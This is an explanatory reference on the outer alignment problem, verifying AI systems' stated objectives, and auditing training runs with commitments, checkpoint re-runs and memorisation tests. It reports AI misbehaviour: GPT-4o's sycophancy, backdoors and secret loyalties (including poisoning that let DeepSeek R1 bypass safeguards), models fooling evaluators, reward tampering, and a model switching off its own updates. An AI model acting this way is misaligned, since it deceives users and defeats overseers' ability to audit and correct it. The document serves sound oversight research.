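# What Verifying an AI System's Stated Objective Can Establish, and the Outer Alignment Problem

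## From what people want to what an AI system does

Companies that build AI systems usually publish some account of what each system is for, such as a formula for ranking posts, a score that a game-playing program learns to raise, or a long document on how a chatbot should behave. This account is the system's *stated objective*. Outsiders have good reason to check it, because a company could train a model on something else or alter the product after training. But even if the account is true, the objective may be a bad one, and a system that does exactly what its developer declared can produce results that nobody wanted, including the developer. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and they call the problem of choosing a training objective that matches that intention the *outer alignment problem*.

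Several steps lie between what people want and what a system does in use, and something can go wrong at each of them. Five things need separate names:

1. The *intended goal* is what the people responsible for a system want it to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down.
2. The *stated objective* is what the developer declares that it trains or builds the system to do.
3. The *training signal* is the set of scores, examples and corrections that changed the model during training.
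4. The *learned goal* is what the trained model in fact pursues, so far as it pursues anything consistently.
5. The *deployed system* is the model in use, together with its system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation), its filters and any other changes that the operator makes while it runs.

People can rarely write down the intended goal in full. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses the example of a self-driving car. Its makers want it to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to express all of that as a formula a computer could optimise. Developers therefore optimise a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal.

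### The forms a stated objective takes

The simplest form is a *loss function*, a formula that scores each of a model's outputs by how wrong it was. When a language model learns to predict text, its loss on each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, shifts all of them slightly in the better direction, and repeats this many times. A *reward function* instead gives higher scores to better outcomes, such as a point for a won game, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This is called *reinforcement learning*. With either kind of formula, the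 stated objective and the training signal are nearly the same, provided that the developer trained with the formula it published.

There is no such formula for most of what people ask of a chatbot. One way around this is a *reward model*, a second network that learns to score answers from human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose one answer over the other. (Under the standard formula, people would prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73 per cent of the time.) The developer then trains the chatbot against the network's scores. The developer can state the procedure, "we reward what our raters prefer", but the actual scores depend on who the raters were and what the network learned from their choices.

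In practice, developers combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the new version on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. The new version then responds to prompts, and OpenAI rates the responses using several reward signals and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

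Those written rules are the third form. A *model spec* is a published document describing how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a chain of command for deciding which instruction the model should follow when several conflict. Anthropic's spec, *Claude's Constitution*, mostly describes the values and judgement Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and explains why. Anthropic wrote it with Claude as the primary reader, whereas OpenAI wrote its spec mainly for people.

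Developers cannot compute a loss directly from prose, so they must first turn the text into examples and scores. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one way to do this for gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that OpenAI released. The researchers wrote constitutions of five rules each. Claude Opus 4.6 produced documents describing the rules in various settings, and the researchers trained the small model on those documents. Next, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which one of the rules applied. The small model answered them with the constitution in its instructions, and the researchers kept only the answers whose content and reasoning agreed with the rules. They then removed the constitution from the instructions and trained the model on the remaining question-and-answer pairs, so that it would learn to answer the same way without seeing the rules. In the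 last stage, reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each new answer against the constitution, and its verdict supplied the reward over 60 training steps. The question-and-answer training and the reinforcement learning also included mathematics and programming problems.

The constitution affects the parameters only through a model's reading of it, in the documents, the filtered answers or the judge's scores. A developer could therefore publish its constitution honestly and still train on scores from a judge that misreads one of its rules. Commercial training works similarly, at least in outline. Anthropic reports that Claude itself uses the constitution to construct training material, including conversations where the document might be relevant, responses in line with it and rankings of possible responses.

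A spec does not tell its reader what the training signal is either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says the company tries to keep the training recipe out of it because recipes change while the desired behaviour stays the same. Yet the spec contains promises about training, including that OpenAI intends to optimise responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. That promise concerns what the company rewards, so reading the model's answers would be a poor way to check whether the company keeps it.

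### Where the steps come apart

Neither company claims that its models match its document. OpenAI usually writes its spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. It gives three other reasons for a mismatch: training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts the spec, no training run can cover every situation users bring, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

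In April 2025, the training signal for one of OpenAI's models drifted away from a stated objective that had not changed. OpenAI's spec discouraged sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The company then updated GPT-4o, at that time a main model in ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, a fault that nobody could have found by reading the spec. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. How much the clicks contributed is uncertain, because the update changed several things at once and the assessment was the company's own,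 made within days.

The gap between the training signal and the learned goal is harder to see, because it can exist even when a system scores perfectly in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a program that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 if the program reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for red things will therefore earn identical rewards in training. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects, the first program still finds the door, while the second competently navigates to a red object instead. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, in general a model's own objective and the training formula only have to agree on the training data.

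The qualification "so far as it pursues anything" in the definition of the learned goal comes from the same line of thought. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Some trained models may likewise produce useful outputs without representing any goal, in which case the learned goal is at most a summary of their behavior.

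After training, the operator can change how the system behaves for users without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around the model. The sycophancy episode is also an example of this. Late on the Sunday after the release, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and it did not begin to restore the earlier model until Monday. In between, the same trained model was running inside a different deployed system, and a report on the model alone would have omitted the difference.

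### Verification, validation and the two alignment problems

Engineers have long used the terms *verification* and *validation* for the two kinds of check that these gaps require. According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in the environment where people will use it. NASA's *Product Validation* describes verification as proof that "the product was done right" and validation as proof that "the right product was done". For an AI system, verification means comparing the system, or the process that produced it, with a statement about it. Validation means checking whether a system that fits the statement would give people what they want.

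NASA also warns that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, which causes delays, rework and occasionally cancellation. It recommends working with a product's future users early on to determine how they will use it, and writing that down, so that the engineers have something to validate against. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has less to validate against, because much of the intended goal is not written down anywhere.

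Alignment researchers divide the problem differently. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the terms, define *outer alignment* as the problem of getting the training objective, the formula used in training, to match the intended goal. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the learned goal to match the training objective. The maze program that chases red things is an inner alignment failure, because its makers wanted it to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic makes roughly the same division when it says that Claude may have acquired flawed values through "flawed value specifications or flawed training methods or both". Researchers disagree about how cleanly the two problems can be separated, and they use "misalignment" in different senses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes between departing from a specified target and producing harmful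 outcomes.

These definitions fit a system with a single formula. When the stated objective is a document, an outer failure can arise in two ways. The document may misdescribe what people want, or the scores and examples used in training may misrepresent the document. The second happens when, for example, thumbs-up clicks reward flattery that the spec discourages. An auditor might catch that by comparing the spec with the training signal, but the comparison would not show whether the spec misdescribes what people want.

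### A feed that follows its formula

The following example is invented. A social media company states that its feed ranks posts by

score = P(like) + 10 × P(reply),

where P(like) is the predicted probability that a user will like the post and P(reply) the predicted probability that the user will answer it. The form is realistic. Twitter's 2023 ranking formula also weighted predicted actions, and according to a file that CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, discusses, it counted one reply as much as 54 likes. Three posts compete for the top of one user's feed.

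| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score under the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a useful guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| B, a taunt | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 |

The company's intended goal is to show people posts they are glad to have read. When asked afterwards, users say they value A and regret B.

In the first case, the operator secretly adds 0.50 to C's score, perhaps because its author is a friend or a customer. This raises the score from 0.25 to 0.75 and moves C from last place to first. An outsider who obtains the predictions and the order of the feed can recompute the scores and see that C should have come last. Verification against the stated formula therefore shows that the deployed system lacks *integrity*, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. If the operator instead raised C's recorded P(reply)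 from 0.01 to 0.06, the formula would give exactly 0.75, and recomputing the scores would not expose the change. A thorough check therefore has to cover the predictions as well as the arithmetic.

In the second case nobody hides anything. The predictions are accurate, the published code is the code that runs, and every score matches the formula. B leads with 0.65, A follows with 0.30 and C comes last. The feed passes every check but still puts the post that users regret above the one they value. In NASA's terms the feed passes verification and fails validation, and in the researchers' terms the failure is one of outer alignment. The order of these two posts depends on the weight given to replies, and any weight below 3 would rank A above B. But the auditor took the weight of 10 from the company's statement and used it as the standard for every comparison, and it was a conversation with users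 that showed the weight was bad.

The company in the second case can now truthfully say that independent auditors have confirmed how its feed works. What did passing the check establish?

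## How researchers separate the right objective from the faithfully followed one

Passing the check established that the company's feed and its formula agree. It did not establish whether the formula is any good, which software engineers were already treating as a separate question in the 1980s. Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, gave advice on finding software problems early, while they are still fairly easy to fix. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits him with two questions that distinguish verification from validation. For verification the engineer asks "am I building the product right?", and for validation "am I building the right product?" Easterbrook (2010), in *the difference between verification and validation*, repeats an answer he drafted in the 1990s for a NASA facility that checks software.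 He writes that verification helps determine whether software is of high quality, but "it will not ensure that the system is useful".

Engineers can confuse verification with validation. In a talk titled *Validation: Losing its Differentiation*, Armstrong (2011) describes verification as establishing that a product corresponds to its specification. Yet one definition of validation on the same slide is "ensuring compliance against an original requirement". A product can comply with a badly written requirement and still be the wrong product. Comparing a chatbot's answers with its developer's constitution is verification, but AI auditors can also mistake it for validation.

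### From software to trained models

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, applied Boehm's questions to AI and added two further topics. Their article, which first appeared in 2015, was the basis for an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. It has four headings:

- *Verification* means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
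- *Validity* means ensuring that a system with those properties does not have unwanted behaviours and consequences.
- *Security* means preventing unauthorised parties from deliberately manipulating the system.
- *Control* means keeping people able to intervene once the system is running.

The form of a proof shows how verification differs from validity. A theorem about an AI system reads "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a self-driving car, φ might be a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, and ψ might be that the two cars never collide. The theorem can be correct and the result still bad, either because real traffic violates φ or because ψ is a poor requirement. This ψ, for example, is satisfied by a car that never leaves the garage. Russell and colleagues add that nobody can verify ψ itself this way, because "beneficial"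 and "desirable" have no formal definition that a proof could use.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), which drew on comments from more than 100 conference participants, still uses both of Boehm's questions nearly word for word. It defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Those parties often want different things. For example, a feed that holds people's attention may meet its developer's needs but fail its users. Verification is easier in this respect because everyone can compare the system with the same specification.

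Trained models add a complication, because programmers write the training procedure rather than the behaviour itself. In 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind distinguished three specifications, which MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* sums up as the wish, the design and the behaviour. The *ideal specification* is what the system's creators have in mind, the *design specification* is the objective function that training explicitly optimises, and the *revealed specification* is how the system actually performs. A developer can therefore make mistakes both in turning the wish into a design and in turning the design into behaviour.

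### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues divided the problem similarly a year later, but their inner half is narrower than DeepMind's gap between design and behaviour. They call the training procedure the *base optimiser*, and the criterion it uses to select between possible models the *base objective*. A model found by training may also be an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a criterion represented inside it. Such a model is a *mesa-optimiser* (from a Greek word for "below"), and its criterion is the *mesa-objective*. Inner alignment, in the strict sense, is a match between the base objective and the mesa-objective, so a model that does not search in this way cannot have an inner alignment failure, however badly it behaves.

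Researchers soon applied the words to such models anyway. Hubinger has admitted doing this himself and agrees that it has made the definitions fuzzy.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo calls the distinction a core concept of alignment research but finds it hard to pin down. He offers three framings, plus an intermediate one between the first two. The simplest classifies failures by behaviour. Developers train a model until it earns high reward, then observe it in a new environment without further training. If it competently does something undesirable, the failure is outer if the original reward function would score that behaviour highly, and inner if it would score it low. The program that heads for red things in a maze with blue doors earns 0, so its failure is inner. This framing works as long as it is clear how to apply the original reward function in the new environment. In a building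 full of curtained archways and loading hatches, people might reasonably disagree about what counts as reaching a door, and therefore about which kind of failure they were seeing.

Ngo's intermediate framing avoids this by classifying bad behaviour according to its main cause. That cause may be incorrect rewards during training or *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a training process to produce some solutions rather than others that would have earned the same reward. To tell the two apart, one could estimate how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the behaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few training examples would have been enough, and clearly inner if the biases were so strong that almost no correction would have worked. Other cases are a matter of degree, because both causes contribute to everything a model does.

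The next framing applies the same test to what a model is trying to achieve. Ngo defines a model's goals as features of outcomes that it represents internally and that correlate closely with how highly it values each outcome. He calls a model misaligned when what it values for its own sake correlates poorly with human preferences, and he counts this as an outer failure to the extent that different rewards would have prevented it. Under this definition, a model with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Ngo prefers this framing for future systems, though he concedes that it is less precise than the behavioural one. It also requires researchers to be able to find goals inside a network. For instance, he says nobody knew whether the language model GPT-3 internally estimated the value of different conversational outcomes.

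Ngo's last and most speculative framing covers models that keep learning while people use them. If better feedback during use would have changed the model's goals before it caused a disaster, he calls this an online outer failure. He declines to say whether goals that take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates to shift should qualify, because the time available depends on how fast the model could do serious damage.

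Under the causal framings, whether a failure counts as inner or outer depends on the developer's tools. Researchers have proposed rewards that depend on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. If those proposals work, a better reward could prevent faults that look inner today, and Ngo would then call them outer. He regards this as an advantage of his definition, because outer failures are easier to see and fix.

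Researchers also disagree about whether the choice of training situations belongs to the objective. If it does, a developer who builds only mazes with red doors has made an outer alignment mistake. The usual objection is that no training environment matches the world exactly, so nearly every failure that first appears in use would count as outer, and "inner" would no longer describe the kind of failure it was coined for. Hubinger takes the narrower view that outer alignment concerns the objective alone. He asks whether models that did as well as possible on that objective, over all the data and not just the training data, would behave well.

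The table places each scheme on the five steps from intended goal to deployed system.

| Scheme | Term | Where it falls on the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm | Verification | Compares the stated objective with the deployed system |
| | Validation | Compares the intended goal with the stated objective and the deployed system |
| Russell and colleagues | Verification | Compares the stated objective, in formal terms, with the deployed system |
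| | Validity | Compares the intended goal with a system that already meets its stated objective |
| | Security | Protects all the steps from unauthorised parties |
| | Control | Lets people correct the deployed system |
| DeepMind | Ideal against design specification | Compares the intended goal with the training signal |
| | Design against revealed specification | Compares the training signal with the deployed system's behaviour |
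| Hubinger and colleagues | Outer alignment | Compares the intended goal with the training signal |
| | Inner alignment | Compares the training signal with the learned goal |
| Ngo, by behaviour | Outer or inner failure | Applies the training signal to bad behaviour in a new setting: a high score means outer, a low score inner |
| Ngo, by causes and by goals | Outer or inner failure | Asks how far a different training signal would have prevented the bad behaviour or learned goal |
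| Ngo, online | Online outer failure | Asks the same about a training signal that continues in the deployed system |

### When the statement is false

None of these rows compares the stated objective with the training signal. The engineers compare a written requirement with the finished product, and the alignment researchers start from the training signal and leave out the developer's public statement.

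Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as the criterion that the training procedure "was using", but later explain that in machine learning, outer alignment means matching "the specified loss function" to the intended goal. These are the same only if the developer trained with the loss function it specified. Researchers discussing their own training run can safely assume this, but an outsider cannot. Suppose a company states that it rewards its chatbot for accuracy, but it also rewards the chatbot for recommending the company's products. Someone who assesses the published objective will find it reasonable, while someone who assesses the real one will not, and they could argue about outer alignment without noticing that they have different objectives in mind.

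Neither Hubinger and colleagues nor Ngo names this gap. The closest category is "tampering failures", which Ngo sets apart in his footnotes. In these, a model earns reward by interfering with the mechanism that supplies it, for example by hacking the computer that calculates the score. The chatbot example doesn't fit this category because the company misreports the reward and the model doesn't interfere with it. Russell and colleagues' definition of *security* covers human culprits, but only unauthorised ones, so it would rarely apply to the people who run an AI company, since they can authorise almost anything.

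Integrity is a better fit, and the invented feed lost it when its operator secretly raised a post's score. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count any "secret or unauthorized" modification that could compromise a system's behaviour as a breach of integrity. A change that the chief executive orders and conceals is therefore a breach because it is secret, even though it is authorised in the ordinary sense. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* ranks the leaders of AI projects as a greater risk for secret loyalties than government officials or foreign adversaries. If that is right, the leader who signs a developer's statement may also be the person best placed to make it false.

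Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can be as crude as a consistent political slant, or it can be a *backdoor*, harmful behaviour that begins when a particular phrase or other trigger appears. The most extreme form they describe is a *secret loyalty*, with which a model would scheme for someone's benefit across many situations and without any trigger. They judged that current models could not do this but might be able to in the near future.

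Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Their summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors, users or others affected. That actor, called the *principal*, could be a government, a company or a single executive. The loyalty may be narrow, such as inserting one known weakness into code on seeing a password, or it may leave the model to judge when and how to help. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already built some narrow loyalties that auditors did not find by questioning the model.

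Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with overt ones, "such as directives documented in a model spec", which they think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with. This applies the distinction between a bad statement of an objective and a false one to loyalty. If a spec openly instructs a chatbot to favour its maker's products, verification will confirm that the chatbot does so, and customers can then object or go elsewhere. If the instruction is secret, customers may read and approve of the spec, then rely on a chatbot that behaves differently from what it describes.

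Integrity and secret loyalty both concern tampering with the system. But a developer might also publish the wrong formula by mistake, or forget to update a document after changing the training. The statement is then just as false, and a judgement based on it will be about the wrong objective. An outsider needs to know first whether the statement is true, and only then, if it is false, why.

### Four failures

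Russell and colleagues repeat a standard textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its own dust container. It repeatedly cleans the floor, dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again, because the objective counts the dirt collected and not how clean the floor is. The robot follows its stated objective exactly, so this is an outer failure.

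For an inner failure, the maze program that chases red things will serve again.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language model R1 on that material, which planted a backdoor that let users get past the model's safety restrictions. Even a sincere description of the training from DeepSeek would have left this out, because an outsider had altered the data. The case is therefore a failure of integrity, but not one of secret loyalty, since the backdoor did not make R1 serve a particular person or organisation.

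Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is much harder to classify. In July 2025 people found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to Kwon and colleagues' summary, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. On that account, training gave Grok an unwanted habit that nobody had specified, which sounds like an inner failure. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* similarly suggests that advancing the chief executive's interests may have been a good proxy for what the training rewarded. But if the people or models scoring Grok's answers had favoured Musk's opinions, the training signal would have been at fault and the failure would be outer. If an employee had secretly trained the habit in, it would be a breach of integrity. An undisclosed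 line in the system prompt could also have produced the same behaviour without any change to the model. Users would have seen the same behaviour in every case, so identifying the cause would take evidence about how xAI trained and deployed Grok.

Whether the Grok episode counts as a secret loyalty depends on which of Kwon and colleagues' definitions one uses. The summary requires that somebody caused the loyalty intentionally, while the paper's abstract only requires that the model's outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure, which could happen by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* avoids the problem by treating a hidden motivation's origin and its aim as separate questions. A model can become loyal to its maker by accident, and an extremist can deliberately insert an ideology that involves no loyalty to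 anyone. The origin matters for prevention because access controls and training logs can stop or expose a person who tampers, but they do nothing about a loyalty that arises from ordinary training. In the rest of this reference, *secret loyalty* refers only to the deliberate kind.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to treat the training objective as something that ought to match what people want, as everything above does. He criticizes a three-part plan: write a loss or reward function that captures what people want extremely well, train a model on it, and get the model to care only about scoring well on it. He argues that each part involves either an unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

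Turner starts from the mechanics of training, in which a loss function supplies changes to a model's parameters. Nothing in that process requires the finished model to want a low loss. He compares the loss function to a chisel, which does not have to resemble the statue. Similarly, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. Raised paws are not the trainer's goal, but rewarding them moves the dog towards standing. A trainer who insisted that every reward express the final goal could not use this method.

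Turner also thinks the plan would be dangerous if it succeeded. A model that cared only about how many diamonds an evaluator believes its plans will produce would have a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator into reporting an enormous number. If any such plan existed, a very capable model would probably find one, so the developers would have to build an evaluator that no plan could fool. A model that cared about the diamonds themselves would have no reason to look for such plans. Turner would therefore stop trying to build that evaluator and work out how to train models that care about the right things.

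Turner cites people as evidence that this can happen. The brain has reward circuits, yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not doing what would best activate those circuits. Turner concludes that human values grew out of a reward system that neither expressed those values nor became the thing people care about. Although this argument occupies much of his case, he counts it as only about one bit of evidence, which should roughly double the odds against the outer and inner framework.

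Some of Turner's critics accept the chisel comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They say that if rewards shape a model only indirectly, developers have even less control over the result than the older picture suggested, so alignment is harder. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares the idea that training produces reward-seekers to Newtonian mechanics, which is not quite true but is simpler to reason with than quantum mechanics. Turner accepts this simplification for chess, where winning has a precise definition and a developer can reward wins directly.

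The most practical reply concerns errors in the reward. A model in training keeps meeting new situations, and someone or something has to score what it does. If a developer who wants a diamond-loving model sometimes rewards it for cubic zirconia, an imitation diamond, the model will come to value something a little different from diamonds. Turner responds that the importance of these errors depends on how they affect the model at the time, and that scores probably matter most in early and middle training, when the model's values are still forming. He thinks a very capable model could later switch off its own updates if it did not want to change. On this account, the scores can be less accurate, but their quality still matters.

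The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Paul Christiano, whose description of the older plan Turner had criticised, explained that a reward only has to track how good an action is well enough, in the situations a model can reach, that the model cannot predict where the two differ. Turner agreed. Hubinger has also said that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to assume that developers should first look for a loss function expressing the right goal and then for a model that pursues it. He now prefers to ask developers what kind of model they hope to get and why their training should produce that model rather than another.

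Turner argues persuasively that a reward function does not have to be safe for a powerful optimiser to maximise, but his essay deliberately put off proposing an alternative to the old plan. Even if he is entirely right, a developer would still have to ask whether its training signal produces the behaviour people want, and an outsider would still have to ask whether the developer used the signal it described. If anything, Turner's view makes the second question harder to answer. If rewards matter because of the changes they cause during training, two developers could use the same formula on different examples, or in a different order, and end up with different models. An outsider would therefore need to know the examples and their order as well as the formula.

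### What carries over from the statement to the system

Suppose a group of users, regulators or philosophers has studied a stated objective and concluded that any system that follows it would serve people well. The group can apply this conclusion to a particular company's product only once someone has verified that the product follows the objective. Verification does not establish whether the objective is good. If the group had instead concluded that the objective is harmful, a successful check would count against the product.

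The judgement and the check must concern the same step. If auditors confirm that a company trained a model on a certain reward function, they have confirmed something about the training signal. A group that likes the goal the function expresses cannot yet draw a conclusion about the model, because the model may have learned to chase red things. The group would also have to judge what training on that function tends to produce, or the auditors would have to examine the model itself. The operator could also have changed the system after training. The invented feed doesn't have this gap because its formula ranks the posts directly. Once the auditors have ruled out secret adjustments, a judgement of the formula is also a judgement of the feed.

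## Proving that training used the stated objective

Nobody can tell from a finished model's parameters which reward function produced them. An outsider who wants to confirm that a company trained on the reward function it published therefore needs a record of the training run that the company could not easily have made up afterwards. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce such a record, which differ mostly in how much the outsider can see and what the outsider has to take on trust.

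### Committing, logging and re-running

Most proposals begin with a *commitment*. The developer runs a file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters called the file's fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file private. If the developer later gives the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed. A commitment does not show that the developer ever used the file, so a further check is needed.

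Take again the chatbot company that claims to reward accuracy and secretly also rewards recommendations of its own products. An audit of its training would go like this:

1. Before training, the company publishes fingerprints of its training code, its data (including the order in which the model will see them), the reward model that scores the answers, and the *random seed*. The seed is a number from which the computer generates all the "random" choices in a run, including the model's starting parameters, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce those choices.
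2. During training, the company saves a copy of the parameters at regular intervals and publishes a fingerprint of each copy. The copies are called *checkpoints*, and the stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. After training, the auditor picks some segments at random. For each one, the company hands over the checkpoint at the start, the data, the code and the reward model.
4. The auditor checks the fingerprints, re-runs the segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

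Wherever the company used the hidden reward, its parameters moved partly towards answers that recommend its products. The auditor's re-run uses only the accuracy reward, so it ends somewhere else. (In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training examples, so the record would also have to contain those answers and their scores.)

The auditor cannot insist on an exact match, because hardware introduces small errors and no two training runs end with exactly the same parameters (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). The auditor therefore divides the gap between the two runs' final parameters by the distance the parameters moved during the segment. If both runs moved the parameters by 10 units and finished 0.1 units apart, the error is 0.1 / 10, or 1 per cent. The auditor has to choose a threshold for this error. A lower threshold lets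 the auditor catch smaller alterations but raises the risk of accusing an honest developer.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the core of this procedure for two other purposes. A company could use it to prove that a stolen model was its own, and anyone who spreads training over other people's computers could use it to check that those computers did the work. Passing the test shows that someone carried out the computation that leads from the starting parameters to the final ones. The developer only has to log more than usual, but everyone involved has to trust the verifier, who can recompute as many steps as the budget allows.

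The security of proof-of-learning depends on training being hard to run backwards. A thief who has only the finished model would need to invent a plausible training history for it, and Jia and colleagues calculate that inverting the training steps takes at least as much work as the training did. That should deter a thief who wants to avoid the expense of training, but it is less of an obstacle to a developer with something to hide, who has already paid for one run and might be willing to pay for another.

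Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, called *proof-of-training-data*. The developer must be unable to pass off a false dataset as the real one, even with far more computing power than the original run used. This requires fixing the seed and the order of the data in advance. Otherwise, the developer might later choose ones that give a second, innocent-looking run ending in the same model. Other researchers had already found weaknesses in the original proof-of-learning scheme, and the newer methods include revisions that address them.

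### What a random sample can catch

Re-running all of training would be the most thorough check, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined. Auditors therefore have to settle for checking a sample.

Suppose a company logged 10,000 segments and used the hidden reward in 100 of them, or 1 per cent. If the auditor re-runs 300 segments chosen at random, the chance that all of them are unaltered is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so the auditor catches the company about 95 per cent of the time. But if the company altered only one segment, the auditor's chance of picking it is only 300 in 10,000, or 3 per cent. The table gives the chance of catching at least one altered segment.

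| Altered segments, out of 10,000 | 300 re-run | 1,000 re-run | 3,000 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |

The chance of detecting altered segments depends much more on the share altered than on the length of the run. If 1 per cent of segments were altered, re-running 300 would catch the alteration about as reliably in a run of a million segments as in a run of 10,000. Sampling is a poor way to find a single altered segment, however. For a 99 per cent chance of finding one among 10,000, an auditor would have to re-run 9,900.

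These figures assume that the company cannot predict which segments the auditor will choose and that re-running an altered segment always exposes the alteration. The second assumption is doubtful because a very small change might fall within the allowance for hardware errors. Choi and colleagues accept that any efficient method will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples.

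How much this matters depends on what the company is hiding. A reward for promoting the company's products would probably have to operate through much of a chatbot's training to have a noticeable effect, and sampling is good at finding something that widespread. A backdoor may need only a little training, so a sample could easily miss it. It also matters how willing the company is to risk being caught. Choi and colleagues assume a developer who will lie only if it is very likely to get away with it. A 26 per cent chance of exposure might deter such a developer if the penalty were severe, but 3 per cent probably would not.

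### Testing the data without re-running the training

An auditor can at least partly check the unsampled segments too. Choi and colleagues found a test that takes little compute and can be applied to every segment. It relies on language models briefly memorising what they have just trained on. Immediately after training on a segment, a model predicts the text in it a little better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades.

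The auditor measures the advantage by subtracting the model's loss on a passage the company claims to have used from its average loss on text kept out of training. If the average loss on the unseen text is 3.00 and the loss on the passage is 2.90, the advantage is 0.10. If the company's record is accurate, the average advantage for a segment's text is greatest at the checkpoint saved just after that segment. If the company made up the checkpoint or trained on something else, this peak should be missing.

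The same effect limits how much of its declared data a company can secretly skip. The auditor measures how much the advantage jumps from one checkpoint to the next, first for unseen text, and finds the value below which the lowest 10 per cent of those jumps lie. Passages that the model did train on rarely fall that low. Passages that the company skipped behave just like unseen text, so about 10 per cent of them do. If the company skipped a fraction κ of the segment, then

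share of passages below the line ≥ κ × 10%.

If the auditor finds 4 per cent of the declared passages below the line, κ can be at most 4 / 10, so the company skipped no more than 40 per cent of the segment. Even if the company skipped nothing, perhaps 1 per cent of the passages would fall below the line by chance, and the auditor could conclude only that it skipped no more than 10 per cent. The test can therefore rule out large omissions more convincingly than small ones.

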